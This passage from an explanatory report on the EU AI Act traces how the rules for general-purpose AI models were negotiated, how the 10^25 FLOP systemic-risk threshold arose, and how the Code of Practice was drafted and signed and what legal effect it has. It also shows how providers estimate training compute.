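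They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits and how they tested it. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. Sanctions might follow later if developers repeatedly broke the code, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

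Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the paper was expected to speed up the talks, but they stalled at first. Three days before the paper appeared, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said that delegating the matter to later acts was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models.

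The next day, Spain circulated a full draft in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note dated 28 November with the same title as the October one. The draft dropped the vetted red-teamers and the independent audits, and the presidency described what remained as "only very limited obligations". A footnote included a request for a recital on model cards. But the draft kept two tiers and legally binding duties, both of which the three governments had opposed. It also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which the Act still uses.

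The idea behind the Code of Practice predates the three-country paper. The October plan already included a voluntary code of conduct, but only to help providers of very capable models assess and reduce risks. After the paper, codes became a way for every provider to show compliance with its main duties. The November draft attached a presumption of conformity to an approved code, but the final law does not.

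Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after a final round that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, put at 37 hours (*Statement by Commissioner Breton*, 2023). Some governments were still unhappy with the rules on foundation models. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* recounts that they began to discuss alternatives, knowing that four member states can be enough to block a law in the Council. They did not block the Act, and the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February 2024.

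### One model under each version

Suppose the Californian company trained its model with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. It has 4,000 registered business users in the EU and does not rule out high-risk uses. Each version would have treated the company differently.

| Version | What the Californian company would have owed |
|---|---|
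| Commission, April 2021 | Nothing specific to general-purpose models |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Nothing for releasing the model; the Lisbon company carries the high-risk duties |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, judged against every possible high-risk use; help for the Lisbon company |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would decide later |
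| Parliament, June 2023 | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, energy savings, documentation, registration and a copyright summary |
| Spanish plan, October 2023 | Documentation, evaluation, copyright measures and support for downstream testing; outside red-teaming and audits if "very capable", a line without a figure |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | A model card under a code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
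| Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Evaluation, documentation, copyright duties and marking of AI output; no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model |
| Deal of December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity, because the model is above 10^25 FLOP |

In the ten days between the last two rows, negotiators lowered the compute threshold by a factor of ten, and the company's model went from the lighter tier to the stricter one.

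### How the line came to be 10^25

In October, the Spanish presidency wanted to single out models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art. It said that no tools yet existed to predict or measure those capabilities, so it proposed training compute as a proxy. It planned to set the threshold to match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that the threshold would cover the most advanced models once the law took effect. The presidency based this on unnamed "very recent research" and acknowledged that the calculations covered only large language models.

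It designed the threshold as a presumption that any model above it was very capable. The provider would have to notify the AI Office, but could argue that its model was not very capable. The Office could also include a model below the threshold. The final law kept this mechanism.

Negotiators had several alternatives to compute:

- *The amount of training data.* The presidency thought this measure might stay stable for longer. It would be hard to compare across text, images and other kinds of data.
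- *The number of high-risk systems built on the model.* This is closer to the harm the Act is meant to prevent, but nobody can count those systems before release, and each one would have to register which model it uses.
- *The number of users.* A provider can count them easily if it sells access through an API. The presidency admitted that it had no method yet for software that people download.
- *Benchmarks of capability.* These measure what lawmakers cared about most, but the presidency considered the tools too immature.

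Compute has a practical advantage over most of these. A developer can estimate it before training ends, so it can trigger duties before anyone uses the model.

The draft of 28 November combined two of the options by presuming systemic risk in any model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A US executive order had set its reporting threshold at 10^26 a month earlier. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that the compute threshold was 10^25 by 7 December, citing a document seen by the news site Euractiv. The number of business users had become one of several criteria for designating individual models as posing systemic risk.

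No published document explains the tenfold cut, but a mismatch in the November draft may have prompted it. The draft's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, yet probably no model on the market at the time had used 10^26 FLOP, so the stricter tier would probably have been empty at first. Lowering the threshold made it consistent with the definition. This is an inference from the texts, and pressure from Parliament for a wider upper tier could have led to the same cut.

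Critics disagreed about whether the new figure was too high or too low. The law professor Philipp Hacker thought it was too high, and estimated in a statement on 9 December that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker, 2023). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had an interest in where the threshold was set, predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had planned to. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) reasoned that few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, roughly the cost of reaching 10^26, while many had spent more than $10 million.

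Hacker was counting the models of 2023 and Clark was forecasting, so their estimates do not conflict. Later developments favour Clark's estimate. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes an assessment that many models have probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

The negotiators expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Recital 111 of the Act calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The negotiators gave the European Commission power to change the threshold by delegated act, although the Spanish presidency had wanted an implementing act, which gives member states more control. The Commission has said it could adjust the threshold or add others.

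### Regulating models or their uses

Slovenia in 2021 and the three governments in 2023 essentially argued that AI causes harm when someone applies it, so the law should regulate applications. This is partly right for the Lisbon tool. An error rate that is harmless in a program that suggests films could be unlawful in one that rejects job applicants, and the Californian company cannot judge that without knowing the use.

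The argument fails when the fault is in the model. If training led the model to mark down foreign names, the Lisbon company might detect the pattern but could not retrain the model, and every other company building on it would have to find the same fault separately. The three governments partly conceded this when they said their codes should secure foundation models "against abuse", which only makes sense if a model can be dangerous before anyone builds a product on it.

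Spain's October note also argued for duties on models because capabilities that developers do not yet fully understand could create risks to public health and a risk of mass disinformation. Nobody would sell a system with "mass disinformation" as its intended purpose, so a law based on uses would have no provider to hold responsible. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes this change in what the law regulates as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

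The case for making model providers share information is therefore strong, and even the three governments accepted a version of it. The case for the stricter tier depends on whether developers can find systemic risks by testing a model before release. In 2023, the Spanish presidency acknowledged that both the understanding of these risks and the tools to address them were "still evolving".

### Protecting European developers

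Cédric O, a former French digital minister with ties to the Paris start-up Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, he argued that rules on model development would burden European start-ups that lacked the resources to comply.

This objection has some force against Parliament's Article 28b, which applied to every foundation model, but it is weak against Spain's two tiers, which reserved the expensive duties for the most capable models. The three governments opposed the tiers too, for a different reason. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports their concern that a code binding only the large, mostly American providers would make customers trust smaller European ones less.

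These two worries are in tension, because an exemption helps small companies if rules are a burden, but small companies should want to be covered if rules earn customers' trust. Spain's November draft offered a way around this by letting providers below the threshold volunteer to follow the full code.

A stronger version of the governments' argument is that European companies might soon cross the threshold themselves. Clark guessed in March 2024 that Mistral's newest large model had cost more than $10 million to train, which would put it around 10^25 FLOP. Mistral could therefore reasonably have expected to face the stricter duties. But the three-country paper doesn't estimate what those duties would cost, so readers could not compare that cost with a training budget of that size.

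France held the Council presidency that drafted duties for upstream providers in May 2022, but the French government opposed those duties eighteen months later. The 2022 text does not prove what France wanted, because a presidency is supposed to broker a compromise. Still, the politics had shifted in the meantime, and the French AI company Mistral had been founded in April 2023.

### Open source

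The Slovenian, French and Parliament texts treated open-source and commercial releases alike. Late in the negotiations, in the draft of 28 November, Spain asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, and the deal included a limited version.

Companies had pressed for something similar. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI asked lawmakers to protect "everyday developers and independent researchers" who share models, and to keep oversight of models that companies release commercially or deploy in systems of concern. It also proposed limiting the rules to models that met criteria for capability and versatility.

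The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) went much further. The forum, an industry association, issued it on 24 October with three companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha. The paper proposed replacing the compute test with a test of openness. Providers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have few duties beyond the basic ones for all foundation models, which included documentation and internal red-teaming. Closed models would require external red-teaming and independent audits.

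Publishing a model lets outsiders find faults that the company has missed or hidden, but it also gives access to people who want to misuse the model. The developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Under the forum's plan, even the most powerful model could have avoided outside testing if its developer published it, while a small closed model could not. The plan also let providers withhold information to protect business secrets and still count as open, which would have encouraged the "open-washing" that the forum complained about.

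Under the deal, publishing a model openly can replace some of the developer's duty to give others information, because anyone can inspect the model. Any duties on systemic risk still apply. The copyright duties also remain, because an author cannot tell from a model's weights whether the developer trained it on their book.

### Tracing influence on the text

The European AI Forum's paper shows why influence is difficult to prove. Its proposed duties for closed models repeat the Spanish presidency's October plan almost word for word, including the phrase "vetted red-testers". The forum accepted the list of duties and changed only who would have to follow it. Someone who compared the paper with a later draft, without knowing the October plan, could easily credit the forum with ideas it had copied.

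The forum did not get its main demand, because the law kept the compute test. Its technical case was weak. It defined FLOPS as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the law counts the total operations used in training. It also tied the measure to ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips developers use to train large models. Its argument that compute alone cannot identify the riskiest models was stronger, but it overstated the point by claiming that compute has no bearing on risk and reveals nothing about a model's capabilities except that the model may be large.

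According to some accounts, Aleph Alpha and Mistral pressed the three governments into writing their paper. O's public warning shows that people close to Mistral wanted lighter rules. Yet the statement Aleph Alpha co-signed a few weeks before the paper did not oppose tiers in principle, while the governments rejected them outright. The companies may have asked for more in private, but their published demands do not match the governments' position.

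The influence of the three governments themselves is easier to document. Between October and late November, external red-teaming and audits disappeared from the draft, codes of practice gained a much larger role, and model cards appeared in a footnote. These changes all fit the paper of 18 November, and the presidency said it had taken member states' latest feedback into account.

AI experts critical of self-regulation also sent a letter of concern to the German government on 28 November. The final text is stricter than that day's draft. It sets a lower compute threshold and requires providers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing. The experts may have contributed to these changes, but Parliament had its own reasons to ask for both. The Stanford scoring had no visible effect on the October plan, although the presidency explained its reasoning there at length.

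Participants' statements add little on the disputed points. Benifei confirmed what Parliament did not want, and Breton recorded how long the last session took, but neither explained why the threshold fell. Lawyers interpreting Chapter V must therefore often work without a record of what its drafters intended. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces the first scholarly commentary devoted to these rules, a joint project with the University of Cambridge. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation, and the commentary sets out the strongest arguments for each.

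## How the Code of Practice was drafted, and what signing it does

Chapter V sets duties for providers of general-purpose models but gives little detail on how to meet them. Article 55, for example, requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks without naming a method. Under the product-safety approach, a harmonised standard would provide that detail. But standards commonly take three years or more to write, and these duties applied from 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force.

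Article 56 provided a stopgap by requiring the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), the dilemma was that detailed rules would have gone out of date before anyone applied them, while vague ones would have left companies unsure what was required. Prović works at the AI Office, so this is close to an insider's account.

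Providers had a reason to cooperate, because Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to write binding common rules itself, through an implementing act, if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025.

### Who wrote it

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office invited people to help draft the Code and opened a public consultation. The European Commission counted almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 participants joined an online kick-off meeting on 30 September. Companies had to show that they did business in the EU or planned to, and civil society groups needed a presence there. Academics needed only relevant expertise, so they could join from outside the EU.

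The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- providers' internal risk management and governance

The chairs and vice-chairs worked without pay and wrote the text themselves. Most had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU. Unlike a committee writing a European standard, the chairs did not have to reach consensus, so they could keep a measure that most participants disliked.

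In each round they published a draft, and participants commented in writing and in working-group meetings. Providers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and had 36 pages. The second came out on 19 December and had 66. According to the European Commission, the chairs had focused on clarifying the text, adding detail and adjusting the measures to the size of the provider. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment, which for many organisations meant working through the Christmas holidays.

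The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March, and in its opening statement the chairs asked for written comments by 30 March. Talks then continued for more than three months without another published draft. The final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission later put the totals at more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

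The AI Office itself wrote the template for the public summary of training data, separately from the Code, although Article 56(2) lists the summary's level of detail among the issues a code should cover. It showed the Code's participants its preliminary ideas and took comments until 31 January 2025. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it signs the Code.

### Three provisions from draft to draft

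The table follows three provisions that participants fought over.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | The same four, plus a structured search for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
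| Outside evaluation before release | Independent expert assessment where appropriate | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Training data obtained from others | Copyright checks before signing a contract for a dataset | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed website opt-outs | No separate measure |

#### The list of risks

The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers could *consider*. A legal argument for this was that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate too. The AI Office had already pointed out in an information box in the second draft that Article 3(65) defines the term, and had suggested that the Code's material on it might belong in Commission guidelines.

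Civil society groups objected, and in March 2025 several members of Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. The final text partly addressed these objections. It left discrimination off the fixed list but requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four on it. Providers run this search themselves, so a risk they would rather not find may go unidentified unless the AI Office asks about it.

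#### Outside evaluation

The Act's negotiators had dropped Spain's proposal for outside red-teamers. The Act requires model evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must do them. Only Recital 114 mentions independent external testing, and it adds the qualifier "as appropriate".

Some large providers therefore argued that compulsory outside testing went beyond the law. Researchers who wanted it replied that a company has an interest in the results of its own tests. The final text keeps the requirement but allows two exceptions. A provider may skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception depends on a shortage of evaluators, so laboratories that make their expertise and availability known make it harder to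 claim.

#### Data from third parties

Many developers train on datasets that someone else collected. The first draft would have required them to check, before contracting for such a dataset, how the supplier had dealt with rightsholders who opted out. The third draft weakened this to reasonable efforts to obtain information, and the final text dropped the measure.

Rightsholders had wanted stronger duties throughout, and a coalition of their organisations called the third draft worse than having no code. Developers objected because they often cannot reconstruct how a supplier crawled the web years earlier. The deletion fits the developers' position, but no public document gives the reason for it. It happened after March 2025, in the period with no published drafts.

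### Where technical input shows

Readers can learn more from the Code's drafts than from the trilogue papers, because they can compare three published drafts with the final text. But the drafts do not show who caused each change, and the chairs signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

Technical researchers influenced the Code most clearly as chairs and vice-chairs. Rishi Bommasani, who had led the Stanford scoring of providers against Parliament's draft, became vice-chair for transparency and helped write the measures on what providers document. Others from technical AI research included Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation.

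The drafters also drew on company practice. As Prović points out, the Code's safety and security framework, a document in which a provider sets out how it will manage systemic risks, mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. The Code adds requirements such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. By publishing their methods, developers had given the drafters a model to work from.

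The influence of individual submissions is much harder to establish. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, describes its own part in the process and puts the number of stakeholders involved at nearly 1,000. When dozens of organisations ask for the same change and the chairs make it, outsiders cannot tell whose comment persuaded them. A researcher can leave a traceable record by proposing exact wording and publishing the submission with its date.

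### Complaints about the process

#### Access for large providers

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants' live contact with the chairs was mostly limited to large online meetings, where few people could speak. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that this gave big technology companies privileged access.

The Commission answered that providers are the Code's main addressees. On its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page of March 2025, it added that the AI Office was making the workshop discussions transparent. *Article 56* gives the Commission's answer some support, because it lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and independent experts "may support the process". The chairs were also free to meet anyone who asked.

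Providers know things the drafters needed, such as how long an evaluation takes or what a log can record, and that justifies workshops on feasibility. It is a weaker justification for separate discussions about which risks the Code should cover, because providers know no more about that than many of the people who were excluded, and they have money at stake.

#### Dilution

Those who thought the Code had grown weaker cited discrimination, third-party data and whistleblowing as examples. Earlier drafts contained provisions to protect employees who report problems, but the final text refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive. Prović notes that the directive would probably not protect staff outside the EU, including in the United States, where several of the largest developers have most of their researchers.

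The second draft also paired its measures with key performance indicators, which Article 56(4) mentions "as appropriate". The final text does not list them separately. Indicators would have given an outside tester something to measure, although those in the second draft were at an early stage and bad ones could have rewarded paperwork.

The charge of dilution is fair for these provisions but not for the Code as a whole, because the final text still commits signatories to outside evaluation and to searching for risks beyond the fixed list. Both commitments go further than the Act's wording.

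#### Overreach

The opposite complaint began with the first draft. The law firm Freshfields concluded in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* that the draft introduced obligations that were not in the Act. Meta made a similar argument against the final text. The European Commission replies that the Code imposes no obligations, because it is voluntary and only helps providers meet duties they already have.

This reply is correct about the law but leaves out how the Code affects providers in practice. If the AI Office uses the Code to judge what a competent provider does, a measure that exceeds the Act can put pressure even on a company that never signed. There is also little formal protection against such measures. Under Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but the article does not require it to check whether the code exceeds them. A signatory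 is unlikely to sue over commitments it accepted voluntarily, so the courts may never decide whether the Code exceeds the Act.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Meta's refusal to sign is evidence against that, although signing does bring advantages.

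### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. Several small companies were no longer listed, while a few others, including the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, had joined. The Commission does not explain the departures.

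| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

xAI said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Article 56(7) does not foresee this choice. It lets providers *without* systemic-risk models limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which means leaving out the safety chapter, and xAI did the reverse. The Commission accepted the signature anyway. xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

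Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not say which measures he meant, so the claim is hard to test. Google had similar worries but signed, and warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had not signed the Code by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This leaves a gap in the Code's coverage, because these companies publish some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

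### What a signature does in law

If the Californian company signs, it takes on no new duty under the Act, because Articles 53 and 55 already apply to it. By signing, the company tells the Commission how it intends to meet those duties, and the Commission then mainly checks whether the company keeps its commitments.

Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with the duties that apply to all providers, until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2) lets them do the same for the duties on systemic risk. In the European Commission's *Article 53*, the sentence after the quoted one gives a presumption of conformity to providers that follow European harmonised standards, and does not mention codes.

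Recital 41 of the EU's Omnibus regulation confirms that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Some papers and summaries state or imply the opposite, including the encyclopedia entry just mentioned, which says regulators assume that signatories comply. The confusion may come from the Spanish draft of November 2023, which did include such a presumption.

In a dispute, the Californian company's records of following the Code would be evidence in its favour, but the Commission would not have to presume that the company complied with the Act. The Commission could accept that the company carried out every measure in the Code and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

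Signing has other consequences too:

- **Fines.** The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine under Article 101. Bertuzzi reports that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny.
- **The first year.** The AI Office promised not to treat signatories as breaking the Act if they had not implemented every commitment at once. The European Commission ended this leniency on 2 August 2026.
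- **Copyright.** Following the copyright chapter helps to show that a provider has the policy the Act requires. It does not show that the provider's training was lawful under copyright law, which the courts decide.

### How the Omnibus changed approval

Under Article 56(6) as it stood until July 2026, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code was adequate and published the result. Separately, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The original wording is available at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

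Lawyers disagreed about which procedure gave a code its legal effect. The Commission relied on an opinion, published on 1 August 2025, that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board reached the same conclusion.

The Omnibus deleted the second procedure. The legislators reasoned that codes have so little legal effect that approval by implementing act was not strictly necessary. The Commission now assesses a code, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment.

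Providers no longer face the risk that the Code would become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had rejected it. That was one possible reading of "general validity", though nobody ever established what the term would have meant. Member states have lost some influence, because they no longer assess codes jointly with the AI Office through the Board, and no committee of their representatives votes on approval.

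The amendment left some inconsistencies that can mislead readers. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 indicates that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough. Recital 117 of the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, still describes approval by implementing act. Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes, but that paragraph concerns the representatives whom non-EU providers appoint. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

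Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still adopt common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

### What a provider that does not sign must show

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties and must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not define "adequate". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

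If the Californian company declined to sign, it might go through the safety chapter measure by measure. Where the Code calls for outside evaluation, for example, the company could propose an internal team that reports to the board and has no part in product decisions. It would then need evidence, beyond a statement that the team is independent, that the team finds dangerous capabilities about as reliably as outsiders would. Results from both kinds of team on the same model would be persuasive.

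The Code is therefore the reference point even for companies that reject it. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests show that the Office expects providers to have either signed the Code or complied with "its three chapters another way". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the authorities, saw the requests from the providers' side.

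The Commission cannot enforce the Code directly. It can fine a company only for breaching the Act or for failing to cooperate with its investigation. A broken commitment is evidence of a breach, but the company may still try to prove that it complied in some other way. Campaigners sometimes talk as if the Code were directly enforceable. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code. The letter's stronger argument is that the EU needs the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations.

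### How the Code develops after signature

The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. It first met at the end of January 2026 to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Outside researchers and companies that did not sign are not entitled to a seat, so some of the discussion about what the measures mean takes place among the companies that have to follow them.

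The Code's wording leaves much open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the text with the usual legal methods, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist for providers. Specialists in aviation or nuclear safety could contribute to work like this without access to a model.

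The AI Office has said it will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. Under Article 56(8), the Office should encourage changes, particularly when new standards emerge.

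## Working out whether a model is covered and whether it poses systemic risk

Chapter V of the Act covers a model if it is general-purpose and its provider places it on the EU market. Stricter duties apply if the model also poses systemic risk. Both classifications depend partly on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat more than 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. Evidence about what the model can do may override either figure.

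Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus did not change the relevant provisions, Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII. Any revision of the guidelines should appear on the European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026 that page listed only the version of 18 July 2025.

### Is the model general-purpose?

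The Commission's guidelines use an indicative criterion to identify general-purpose models. The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this approach because it decided that it could not list every task that a general-purpose model must "competently" perform under Article 3(63).

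The figure comes from Recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The European Commission estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, used about 1.7 times as much compute because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission preferred compute to a parameter count because compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of training data.

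A model can meet the criterion and still fall outside Chapter V if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include a model that transcribes speech, one that sharpens images and one that writes songs, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission sets no benchmark or minimum number of tasks for either exception. A developer who relies on one will need test results on varied tasks and will have to argue about what "competently" means.

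### Is it on the EU market?

A provider can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or a copy on a customer's own servers, or as part of a chatbot or app. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository's host. If a consortium builds a model, the coordinator is usually the provider.

Suppose the Californian company supplied its model only in the United States, and the Lisbon company obtained it there and built it into a tool for European customers. The European Commission would still treat the Californian company as the model's provider, unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If it had excluded that use, the Lisbon company would become the provider, even though it did not train the model. A small company that builds on a foreign model should therefore check whether the licence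 excludes use in the EU.

Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. The Commission's FAQ accepts that a version released now may therefore still benefit from the later deadline. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

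### Estimating training compute

#### From the architecture

For most large language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much.

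For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a more detailed calculation for the Llama model and found a difference of about 6%.

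For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters in the formula. If a model has 400 billion parameters but activates 40 billion, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

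#### From the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the training time. Suppose the Californian company used 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 87 days. 87 days is about 7.5 million seconds, so the result is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.5 × 10^6 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak performance that the chips achieve. It is lower than the share of time they are busy, because chips often wait for data. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. An outsider who knows everything about the Californian run except its utilisation can therefore estimate that it used between 1.5 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold across the whole range.

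The peak speed must match the number format the developer used, since chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

Providers may use either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates, partly because a large gap between them can reveal an error or omission. In their comparison of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

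### What counts towards 10^25

For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, but for the 10^25 threshold it generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
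| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models or value functions | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No, if purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

Reinforcement learning is missing from the Commission's list, although developers now use it heavily to improve reasoning. Typically, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. The compute used for the updates clearly counts, and the compute used to generate the attempts very probably does too, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble non-public synthetic data.

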